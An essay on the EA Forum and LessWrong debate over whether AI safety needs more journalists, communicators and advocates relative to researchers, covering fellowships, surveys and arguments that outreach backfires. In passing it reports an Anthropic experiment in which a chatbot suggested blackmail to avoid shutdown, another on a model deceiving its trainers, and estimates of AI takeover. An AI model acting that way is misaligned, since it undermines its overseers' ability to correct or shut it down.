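# The EA Forum and LessWrong debate over communications and media careers in AI safety

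## How AI safety's distance from the media became a careers question

AI safety is the research, policy and public work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of the field's debate about careers takes place on two websites. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and became an early venue for arguments about dangerous AI. Readers of both sites vote on posts and reply at length, and writers often publish the same piece on both. The readers include researchers, donors, students choosing a career and people who run training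 programmes, so someone who recommends a career there may also be recruiting for it.

Two concepts recur in these arguments. Neglectedness is how little money or labour a kind of work already receives relative to its importance. Marginal value is the good done by one more person or dollar, as distinct from the average so far. Suppose a thousand people research a problem and ten explain it to the public. The researchers may have achieved far more in total, yet an eleventh explainer could still add more than another researcher. Forum users apply this sort of reasoning even to small decisions. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* treats the choice to apply as an expected-value calculation. One reader replied that the calculation should include the demoralising effect of rejection, and was still unsure whether to apply after asking GPT to combine all the terms.

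Christopher Clay argued in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) that training across the field favours researchers over everyone else the field needs. Earlier comparisons between researchers and other roles had hardly included communicators, meaning anyone whose main work is to reach people outside the field, because the field had mostly chosen not to address the public.

### Why the field kept its distance

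The AI safety movement initially focused on people with direct influence over AI. Celia Ford, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), describes years of discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, in long technical posts and closed meetings. This approach was partly meant to be efficient, since ordinary voters do not draft policy proposals. The movement also feared that publicity might start a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if companies and governments came to see it as a prize within reach.

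Ford thinks the fear was reasonable in hindsight and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that introduced the risk to a wide readership and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were technologists and investors, the people the quiet strategy was meant to persuade. This weakens the example as an argument for discretion, because it seems to be at least as much a warning about convincing elites as about informing the public.

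The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that wealthy technology donors had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously (The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the article as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). The money created a supply of trained people for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, a list that does not include newsrooms.

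Ford is not neutral, because the article argues for a broader public movement and Transformer is the in-house publication of the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that trains and funds AI reporters. But people with no media programme to promote have made the same complaint. Ford cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes, and insularity was among the most common answers.

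### Whether to talk to journalists

Distrust of reporters made the distance easier to keep. *How to Talk to Journalists* (2025), by the forum user utilistrutil, a journalist who had covered AI for over a year, reviews LessWrong's earlier advice and finds that it often seems to be "Don't." It quotes Nathan Young, who describes dealing with journalists as "a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". Many LessWrong readers also remember Cade Metz of the New York Times. In 2020 the blogger who wrote the popular Slate Star Codex took it offline because Metz planned to print his real name, and many of the blog's readers thought the article that followed in 2021 was unfair.

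Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, takes nearly the opposite view. Grace talks to journalists as much as possible, in a relaxed way and without much of an agenda. After perhaps hundreds of conversations, Grace can think of about two cases where the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly. Grace does not know whether this approach would be safe for others, who may have more to hide or may see a lie where Grace would see an imperfect summary. Reporters may also be nicer to people who are nice to them. Like most of the evidence for wariness, this is personal experience.

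utilistrutil offers a procedure. The most important step comes before the source shares anything: agree on how the reporter may use it. Phrases like "off the record" are ambiguous, so utilistrutil would replace them with two questions. To whom will the article attribute the information? And will the reporter quote or paraphrase? Until the reporter agrees to something else, everything is on the record, and a source who speaks first and sets terms afterwards has no agreement to rely on. Speaking "on background" usually means that the reporter may print the material under a description such as "a former employee". Going off the record protects a source less than people expect, because the reporter can take the tip elsewhere, confirm it and attribute it to someone else. No law enforces these agreements. Reporters keep them because breaking them would damage their reputations. For the call itself,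 utilistrutil suggests preparing one to three points with a simple analogy for each, and refusing unwelcome questions openly instead of dodging them.

In a companion post, the same writer argues that anyone whose plan for safe AI depends on companies, officials or voters acting can use the press to reach them. When safety researchers refuse to talk, the writer says, reporters fall back on company press offices and opponents of regulation. One quotation can be enough to connect a news story to the larger risk.

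The objection in the comments was about honesty. If a machine publishes the opposite of one statement in ten, and the inverted statement might be the most important one, is a person who types only true statements into it blameless? utilistrutil answered that actual inversions are rare, and that errors tend to occur where nobody is checking, such as in a hurried explanation of how a language model works. That answer is a working reporter's impression rather than a count of errors, and reporters benefit when sources agree to talk. The advice on terms is sound either way, since it protects the source more than the reporter.

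### From awareness to recruitment, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 forum users were still arguing over whether to raise public awareness at all. One EA Forum writer described a rough consensus that blunt talk about AI risk would cause social havoc. On this view, people would think of lost jobs or robots from films, and those who did follow the argument might panic, crash the stock market or stop obeying the law because they thought the end was near. Others warned that outreach could backfire, for instance by drawing more people into building AI.

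People already doing awareness work replied that the risk was already public. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all sought publicity for it, and there were talks and videos with millions of views, but none of this had changed opinion much. They guessed that a typical news outlet ran a few articles a year on the subject, against dozens or hundreds on climate change. They therefore thought a beginner's first article was unlikely to do harm, and that real progress would take skill, time and a budget. AI safety already had famous people speaking about it, which complicates the picture of a silent field, but it lacked people who did awareness work for a living.

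The first programme to train such journalists, the Tarbell Fellowship, began the same year. It started as a project of Training for Good, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, according to *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open*.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Press interest jumped, and a Fox News reporter raised the subject at a White House briefing. The forum post *Keep Making AI Safety News* (2023) urged AI safety communicators to accept every invitation, arguing that sustained coverage mattered more than careful wording. A critic replied that guests need to take more care than usual on television, because it pushes them into ready-made roles such as enemy of the AI labs. The critic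 added that heavy attention had helped to politicise global warming.

The largest single shift towards communications and policy was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that had spent many years on technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with communications in support, and would probably rank both above research. He explained that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, and that the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss the danger, which gave government action a better chance. MIRI's *April 2024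 Newsletter* called "broad public communication and policy change" its new top priority.

Most of the forum readers who commented were pleased, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research. This was a serious objection on a site where people compare careers, because a communicator who discourages two good researchers may do more harm than good.

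MIRI's communications manager set out the details that May in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it wanted to say so bluntly because it thought other organisations were already offering a diluted message. Its main audience was policymakers, but it also wanted to reach the public because elected officials want to please their constituents.

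The chief obstacle was staffing. MIRI wanted people who wrote superbly, used only valid arguments and shared its outlook, but it found few who met all three criteria. The manager felt that it was easier to teach a good writer about AI risk than to teach someone who already agreed to write very well. If so, the field should look for communicators among people who have never read either forum. In a later recap, MIRI called growing the communications team a major focus for 2024 and beyond.

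Programmes for outsiders followed. In 2025 FLI opened a "digital media accelerator", whose application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In September 2025 Mox, a community space in San Francisco, proposed a paid three-month fellowship for twenty AI safety video creators. Another fellowship for creators, the Frame Fellowship, finished a round in Berkeley in spring 2026. Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot of grants to newsrooms for 2026. By October of that year, it aimed to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

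### The kinds of work on offer

"Going into communications" can mean three rather different jobs.

Newsroom journalists report and write for a news outlet, whose editors decide what runs. When they cover AI, they start from questions and have no policy to promote. Forum members who enter newsroom journalism usually do so through the Tarbell Fellowship, a full-time, one-year programme. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows in the 2027–28 programme take a remote course in AI and journalism from June, meet for a week-long summit in August, and then work as reporters in a host newsroom from September to May, with a possible further year. Past hosts include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Fellows receive $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years of professional experience, receive $115,000 to $135,000.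 Applicants take a work test and then interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms. The partner newsrooms are in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong, and Tarbell rarely sponsors visas. Applications closed on 22 November 2026.

The pay has risen fast. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* offered up to $50,000 for the placement, and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* offered $60,000 to $80,000 to fellows below senior level. Places remain few, though in 2025 the Tarbell Center planned to increase them from 16 a year to 20. In a fundraising appeal, it reported that 42% of those who had completed the full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed at their host newsroom with Tarbell funding, or had left journalism.

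Tarbell does not present itself as an advocacy group, and it funds reporting that its staff disagree with. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's funding since 2022 at about $26 million. About 89% came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and 8% from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, a company that Tarbell's fellows cover. Fellows answer to editors at their host newsrooms, but those newsrooms also benefit from the money because Tarbell funds the placements.

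Communications and advocacy staff work for an organisation with a position. They write its op-eds and website, brief reporters, arrange podcast appearances and speak for it in public. Advocacy means persuading the public or officials to accept a conclusion or take a particular action, and independence is not part of the job. MIRI required its first key hires to agree with its outlook.

Video makers and other creators fall somewhere between. Most work for themselves and choose their own subjects. They don't need an editor to approve a headline, as a newspaper reporter would, but they depend on an audience, a platform and often a sponsor. Much of the work is finding a story in a research paper and packaging it. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told a Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a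 shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the paper. It then drew 10 million views.

Presenters do not always agree with their sponsors. The YouTube presenter Hank Green made a paid post with ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, but he still leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is "silly".

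The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week incubator for people who post on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, recruits for this kind of work. Its co-founder Akshyae Singh told Transformer that the catastrophic risks are not hard to explain to people without technical training. The round that ended in spring 2026 had about a dozen fellows, most of them experienced creators who were new to AI safety. One had made videos about novels, and others came from climate activism. During the eight weeks, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that included both workplace automation and extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts as JatGPT, covers AI mainly through jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women. Another fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

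## The view that the field needs more communicators relative to researchers

People who want more communicators rarely set the argument out in full, but most versions of it rest on three premises:

- What outsiders believe, and what governments are willing to do, now limits AI safety more than a shortage of research does.
- Very few people work on changing either.
- Training programmes and status steer newcomers into research anyway.

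If all of this is true, one more communicator should do more good than one more researcher.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

A LessWrong post of April 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, makes a mild case for more communicators, arguing that outreach could buy time for technical researchers to finish their work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) goes further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, arguing that the field already knows enough to act. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that presses officials to take AI risk seriously, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

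Segerie's main evidence is that AI companies have not adopted safety measures that researchers worked out long ago. In 2024 SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score 59%. Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but that companies have little time or willingness to adopt them.

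Segerie uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Greenblatt had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and about 7% under a strong international agreement that slowed development, a cut of 84%. Greenblatt then commented that the benefit now looked significantly smaller, and the revised figure under an agreement is about 19%, a cut of 58%. These are one person's guesses, and even if they are right they don't compare the value of communicators with that of researchers, because an agreement would help partly by allowing more time for technical work.

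One commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough. Segerie replied that he had never claimed they would control a superintelligence. He argued that they would reduce the risk from present and near-future systems, and that incident reports and outside testing would show when existing methods begin to fail. This is a good reason to adopt the measures, but it doesn't settle which shortage is worse, because the field could lack political will now and still lack a working alignment method later, when it needs one.

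Based on impressions from two years of meetings, Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 policymakers with the most influence over AI have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also reports that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas). That number was doubling about every five and a half months, which could mean either that advocacy works or that belief is spreading without much help from it.

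Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter then used an AI model to search the submissions by meaning and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie later counted about nine that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. His original word search had understated how many submissions raised such concerns, though very few mentioned extinction.

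Accidents prompted much of the safety regulation in aviation and nuclear power. Segerie argues that AI safety advocates shouldn't wait for one, because a shocking event changes policy only if people already know what it means. Many in AI safety had expected that evidence of a model deceiving its trainers would be the signal to shut everything down. When Anthropic published an experiment of that kind, experts spent the following days debating whether it counted as such evidence. Yet Segerie concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking abilities, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society groups combined. If so, advocates may matter most in the weeks after such an event, and Segerie admits that CeSIA was too slow to make use of this one.

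Segerie mostly wants more people to talk to ministers' advisers, civil servants and other insiders, so his argument favours advocacy jobs over YouTube. CeSIA helped bring about a 40-minute French video on superintelligence that drew 5 million views, but he says CeSIA's concrete policy wins came from face-to-face conversations. A commenter objected that elected officials need votes, so public concern eventually reaches those meetings. Segerie thinks the link between public concern and policy is too slow and loose to count on.

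### How few people do the work

Segerie's main figure for neglectedness is 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It comes from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, who published it in 2025 while urging the field to move people and money out of research. Most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe based the ratio on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, from which he counted 202.5 full-time posts in research and 55.75 in advocacy.

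The estimate covers only AI governance in the United States. Green-Lowe left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and people who recruit or raise money for the field, and he kept the list of names semi-private. The ratio changes slightly depending on how borderline cases are counted. He excluded CAIP's ten staff because he thought all of them would very likely need jobs in other fields soon; counting them as advocates would make the ratio about 3.1. Counting the 22 staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI as researchers would make it about 4.

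A bigger problem for career advice is how Green-Lowe defines the two groups. He counts both lobbyists and communications directors as advocates and has no category for journalists or video makers, so the 3.6 figure is of very little help to someone choosing between an alignment lab and a video channel.

Judging the ratio also requires a view of what it should be. Green-Lowe argues that policy research helps only when an advocate carries it to someone with power, so three researchers per advocate is too many. Segerie would like equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. The case for more advocates seems largely right for papers about regulation, but much less convincing for technical work, which can reach AI companies directly. One commenter on Green-Lowe's series argued that companies would adopt a solution to alignment if it were cheap enough, and that many people find this more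 promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars.

Still, advocates are scarce. Segerie cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, showing that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He guesses that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI risks.

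### Why newcomers go into research

Christopher Clay's 2025 post on the talent pipeline drew on about 30 hours of research and began with his own difficulties. After a selective fellowship for pre-university students, he spent six months applying to programmes without success. He counted over 20 full-time AI safety fellowships but knew of only 3 for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of those 3 accepted more than 2% of applicants.

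Clay thinks this system wastes talent. Someone better at research than 94% of applicants may narrowly miss a fellowship, even though they might have been better than 99% at advocacy. Those who get in have shown employers that they are committed, and some later move into advocacy or management, even though that may be only their second-best skill.

But the 2% figure means that at least fifty people apply for each place, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field lacks willing communicators. The shortage seems to be of places, or of money to pay for them.

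Clay relied on Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, a survey of 25 leaders, for evidence on which skills the field needs. On a seven-point scale, respondents gave leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0, and media and public engagement was among the highly rated skills. But the question was about effective altruism as a whole, which also includes work on global health and animal welfare. The forum's organisers had also chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, and some were there because they worked in communications, so the group was likely to rate media skills highly.

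Clay described the top seven skills in the survey as all related to management or communications. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring replied that leadership and policy expertise are "emphatically not" management or communications, and that the field already puts considerable effort into training policy people. Without those two skills, the survey is much weaker evidence that the field needs more communicators. The commenter agreed, however, that people with technical backgrounds tend to underestimate the value of communications.

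The same commenter would rather hire a researcher and teach them to manage than hire a professional manager and try to teach them enough technical material to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and described teaching maths to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation until all of them dropped out. These replies are persuasive about managers of technical teams, but less so about writers and video makers, who need to understand research without directing it. MIRI's view that good writers can pick up the subject is consistent with this.

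Training has grown since Clay's post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review by someone with four months in the field, puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. It also counts 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, though unlike Clay's count, this one isn't limited to full-time programmes. There are still few programmes for generalists, who run organisations and events. The review has no category for communicators, which may be a sign that the field has done little to study its need for them.

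Status, like training, draws people toward research. Researchers can show a future employer their publications and citation counts, but Segerie writes that "There is no h-index for minds changed," referring to a score based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers. He adds that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, although officials may need to hear it from several independent people before they believe it.

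### What leaders of the field want to fund

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed attendees about where the field should put its resources and published the answers of the 59 who consented. One question asked respondents to pick, from a list of 14, up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety came tenth, with 15% choosing it.

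A commenter, Jan, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas, had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. Jan guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety. One of the organisers agreed that the guests leaned towards a particular outlook, but replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

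Jan complained mainly that the memos promoted another topic, the danger of people using AI to seize power, so the complaint casts less doubt on the result on advocacy. A broader guest list could also have moved that result in either direction. Another commenter's list of groups with distinct outlooks included MIRI and the Pause AI movement, which are both keener on public campaigning than most researchers. The commenter also listed academic machine learning, whose members might well have voted the other way.

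More importantly, the question was about extra resources. A respondent could believe that technical research matters most and also that it already gets most of the money. The case for communicators depends on this kind of marginal reasoning, and the survey is decent evidence that many well-connected people accept it. But respondents were choosing among fields, so those who favored advocacy or policy did not necessarily want more journalists.

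### The case for reporters

A Tarbell employee made that separate case on the EA Forum in early 2025, writing in a personal capacity shortly after joining. The post describes four ways reporting can change how AI develops, with an example of each.

Reporters can scrutinise proposed rules. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, closely followed the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and its coverage may have helped to keep general-purpose models within the law's scope. Reporters can also expose harms. 404 Media revealed that an AI image platform was producing material that "could be categorized as child pornography", and a cloud computing company then stopped working with the platform. Journalism can also bring attention to a neglected subject. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on the "race to god-like AI" reportedly helped to create the political will for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.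 Finally, reporters can uncover what companies hide. After Vox investigated OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, the company promptly changed them.

The Vox and 404 Media stories are the strongest of these examples because a specific company responded to specific facts. Hogarth's essay is a weaker argument for a newsroom career because he was a technology investor, not a reporter.

The post also argues that reporters are scarce. It cites an estimate by a Tarbell colleague, Shakeel Hashim, that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 cover it part-time. Tarbell put the full-time number at "just a few dozen" in a fundraising text. Neither figure comes with a published count, and Tarbell raises money to fill the gap. Still, even a few dozen is small for an industry of this size. According to the Manifund entry on Tarbell, a press corps this small neglects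 technical research findings and policy in places such as China.

The post's boldest claim is that grantmakers value an additional AI journalist more than an additional policy or alignment researcher. Its most likely basis is *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, for which a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, to compare the value of different hires. Based on 50 usable responses, a typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 times as much as a typical technical researcher and 1.7 times as much as a typical policy person. Respondents valued one technical academic as highly as five typical researchers, and 13 such academics as highly as 32.5 "good video explainers", so a good explainer was worth about two researchers.

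These numbers are weak evidence. The blogger called them a very rough starting point, and one reader found the answers on government policy "extremely implausibly bearish". Respondents were also judging the value of a researcher "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate of a training programme rather than the last one admitted, so their answers don't directly support claims about the marginal researcher. A lead of 1.2 to 1 is also so small that a modest difference in talent would reverse it.

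Tarbell's employee distinguishes firmly between journalism and advocacy, and advises people who mainly want to broadcast a conclusion to do something else. This limits how far the general argument for communicators can support AI journalism, because a reporter's job, unlike that of an advocate trying to convince a minister, can include investigating an AI safety group and finding that it has misled people.

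The post faulted many outlets for treating talk of AGI as marketing hype. A commenter replied that scepticism about rapid progress is a legitimate view, that the articles the post criticised gave evidence for their scepticism, and that making support for journalism depend on such opinions would be a huge mistake. The employee conceded that the post had implied too much, but still thought that most coverage either repeats companies' claims or dismisses them wholesale. Another reader said that either position could make an excellent article if the writer gave reasons for it.

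That seems the right standard, though Tarbell's fundraising does not quite meet it. The Manifund entry lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI as a problem and attributes it to how few of them have engaged deeply with the evidence. Some have engaged with it and are still sceptical. A reporter considering the field might reasonably ask whether those sceptics would be as welcome as other journalists.

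### What this means for one person's choice

Even if the field should move towards communications, a particular researcher may be right to stay in research. Suppose a communicator does twice as much good as a researcher, but someone has a 2% chance of getting a communications job and a 5% chance of getting a research job. Applying for the research job then does more good in expectation, because twice 2% is 4%, which is less than 5%.

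Someone else would usually have taken the post, so a successful candidate adds only part of its value. Rethink Priorities asked leaders how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second choice instead of its first. For a junior role the average was $88,737, compared with $272,222 for leaving the role empty. On those figures, the successful candidate adds about a third of what the job is worth. The respondents found these questions hard, and their organisations mostly build the effective altruism movement, so the fraction is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that being much better than the runner-up matters more than choosing the most neglected category of work.

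The shortage of paid work is the other limit. BlueDot's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* says there is "no clear way to make a living producing AI safety content". BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, had given creators just over $200,000 in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the year. It reports that safety organisations want publicity but are wary of hiring creators who don't know the field, and that they usually give communications too low a priority to vet and manage creators closely. In interviews with 31 representatives of organisations concerned with existential risk, some said their organisations couldn't afford a dedicated communications worker and gave the job to staff with other duties. The field's main route into newsroom work is the Tarbell Fellowship, which has about 20 places a year.

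Many people apply for such jobs, but employers still complain that they can't find the right person. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes this pattern in generalist roles, which draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. If communications is similar, an experienced film editor or reporter could be very valuable to the field, while an average graduate with an interest in AI risk would be one of many applicants. BlueDot would rather help people who already write, film or edit well to learn about AI safety than train beginners to make content.

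A commenter on Segerie's post proposed that researchers outside the top tier consider advocacy if they would be reasonably good at it and can get the work. Segerie agreed, and thinks advocacy takes less skill than most people assume. He suggests they start by responding to a government consultation, which requires no job offer and lets them find out whether they can explain AI risk to an official who has never heard of it.

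## The view that outreach can backfire, and the dispute over what to say

People who are wary of outreach worry more about viral videos, famous converts and mass movements than about weak replies to government consultations, which do little damage. They fear that attention will draw more people into building AI, and that frightened people will do something harmful if nobody gives them something sensible to demand. They also fear that a popular movement will stop focusing on extinction or damage the field's credibility, and that alarming claims will reduce trust or encourage extremists. A person can accept one of these concerns and reject the rest.

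### The 2022 argument over buying time

Several of these fears came up in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when Akash (2022) suggested in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many alignment researchers switch to delaying dangerous AI. The appeal was that one person who delayed it by a year would give every alignment researcher another year to work. Most of the suggested projects targeted AI companies and their staff rather than the general public.

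A commenter called Linch was torn, but gave a numerical argument for the sceptical side. Linch had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI's capabilities. One more researcher would then add 1/300 to the alignment effort, while offsetting one person's capabilities work would slow that work overall by only 1/30,000. Someone would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching. But this assumes that each person who tries to buy time offsets only one person working on capabilities, and a regulation can slow thousands of them at once.

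John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion with Thomas Larsen, one of the post's co-authors. Wentworth thought about 80% of the value came from working out which people needed to make which decisions, and then reaching those people. Larsen replied that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, so a good argument would spread from ordinary staff to the leadership. Wentworth agreed that such a small group could be reached, but doubted that general concern would change much without a particular decision to influence.

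Segerie recalls this episode in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He says the community concluded that outreach backfires when people do it poorly, and that they will do it poorly. He thinks this was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time. Wentworth's main claim was milder, that untargeted outreach achieves little for the effort. Whether the outreach is targeted is still a good test of a communications job. A campaign to get particular legislators to back a particular bill passes this test, but a video channel that hopes its viewers will think of something to do does not.

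### Attention that creates more builders

Wentworth gave an example of outreach going badly wrong. Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to accept that AI might be catastrophic, decided that the problem was too little access to the technology and funded OpenAI to share it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also helped motivate OpenAI's founding. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* argues more broadly that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

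The best reply comes from a LessWrong essay, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, which argues that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risks. Perhaps they would have founded the same companies a little later and with less concern for safety. Nobody can check this, but the cautious view also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

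Research can also backfire. A reply on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* pointed out that technical safety work might draw talent into building AI, while public advocacy might achieve what the environmental movement did with clean energy. The writer concluded that either approach could help or harm. If so, the chance of backfire is a reason to compare research and advocacy carefully rather than favour research by default.

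The mechanism has also weakened for companies, because anyone likely to found an AI lab now has already heard of AI. It is still a concern with governments. Wentworth mentioned the fear that attention would push the United States into racing China, and Segerie himself supplies some evidence for the concern. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials about hacking, he saw a big push in the EU for technological sovereignty. Many officials, having learned that AI was powerful, wanted their own, while safety seemed to fall even lower on the list of priorities.

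### Awareness without a demand

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, calls this kind of result "pessimization", which means achieving the opposite of one's goal. In one version, people who care about a problem spread ideas that help others make it worse. This happens most easily when the advocates have no good proposal for what their listeners should do. Ngo thinks early warnings about AI had this effect because they made people aware of a hugely important technology but offered few useful ways to reduce the risk, so ambitious listeners started AI labs.

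Segerie partly agrees, but replies that advocates now have plenty of clear demands. For instance, they can press for enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, or defend state regulations in the United States. This is a good answer for someone meeting a minister's adviser but a weaker one for someone making videos, because a demand helps only if it reaches the audience along with the warning. One EA Forum commenter complained that a popular AI safety channel seemed better at turning its millions of views into newsletter subscriptions than into political action. A listener can also accept the premise but reject the demand, as Musk did.

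The LessWrong essay's broader reply is that Ngo has given a special name to ordinary failure. Activists work on hard problems against strong opponents, and sometimes they lose, make a serious mistake, or see opportunists take up their cause. The essay argues that they should be compared with whoever would have taken their place, not with an imaginary movement that makes no mistakes. It also warns that people who did nothing could use the term to demoralise anyone who tried something and failed. Ngo conceded in the comments that the concept carried this danger, and said that failing to specify its mechanisms more precisely would count against it. This leaves the fairly modest advice to decide what people should do about a danger before telling them about it.

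### What a popular movement might lose

The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, has made the most detailed case against mass campaigning. He notes that useful demands keep changing. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a fixed threshold of computing power, their demand would already be unworkable. Small expert groups can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but a movement's members may see dropping it as betrayal.

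Progress is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could track the number of deaths. No such figure exists for the risk of extinction, so the movement's members have little to keep them focused on it. Leicht expects more popular causes to take over, such as hostility to big technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

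This argument is strong against a campaign for technical rules but weaker against MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. That demand would not need rewriting whenever training methods change, and it is about as easy to remember as "leave the European Union", Leicht's example of a demand that kept a mixed group of supporters together.

Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the field's expert credibility and the public support that politicians believe is genuine. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he argues that opposition to the ban was influential because it looked like a real grassroots revolt. If AI safety donors had organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. As for credibility, research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates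 when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but AI safety's protesters and think tanks might share donors, which would make them easy to link.

He instead proposes narrower groups that speak for young people, workers or artists on the AI questions that matter to them. This is closer to the coalition his opponents want than it first appears. It also doesn't fully avoid the astroturfing problem, since the same donors might fund the narrower groups.

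Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. Industry has organised, and Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million. A related fear is that advocacy will make AI safety a partisan cause. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan, but he also mentions a bill on testing frontier models for loss of control from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill suggests that the parties can still cooperate on AI safety, and advocacy could damage that cooperation if it made the issue more partisan.

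### Alarm, trust and violence

Some of the 2022 critics worried more about outreach's effect on the advocates than on the audience. One commenter on the proposal to buy time predicted that people seeking political influence would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, which would drive away colleagues with high standards and muddle the field's own thinking. In reply, another commenter asked why the field couldn't sacrifice a little integrity while the world was at stake and return to it afterwards.

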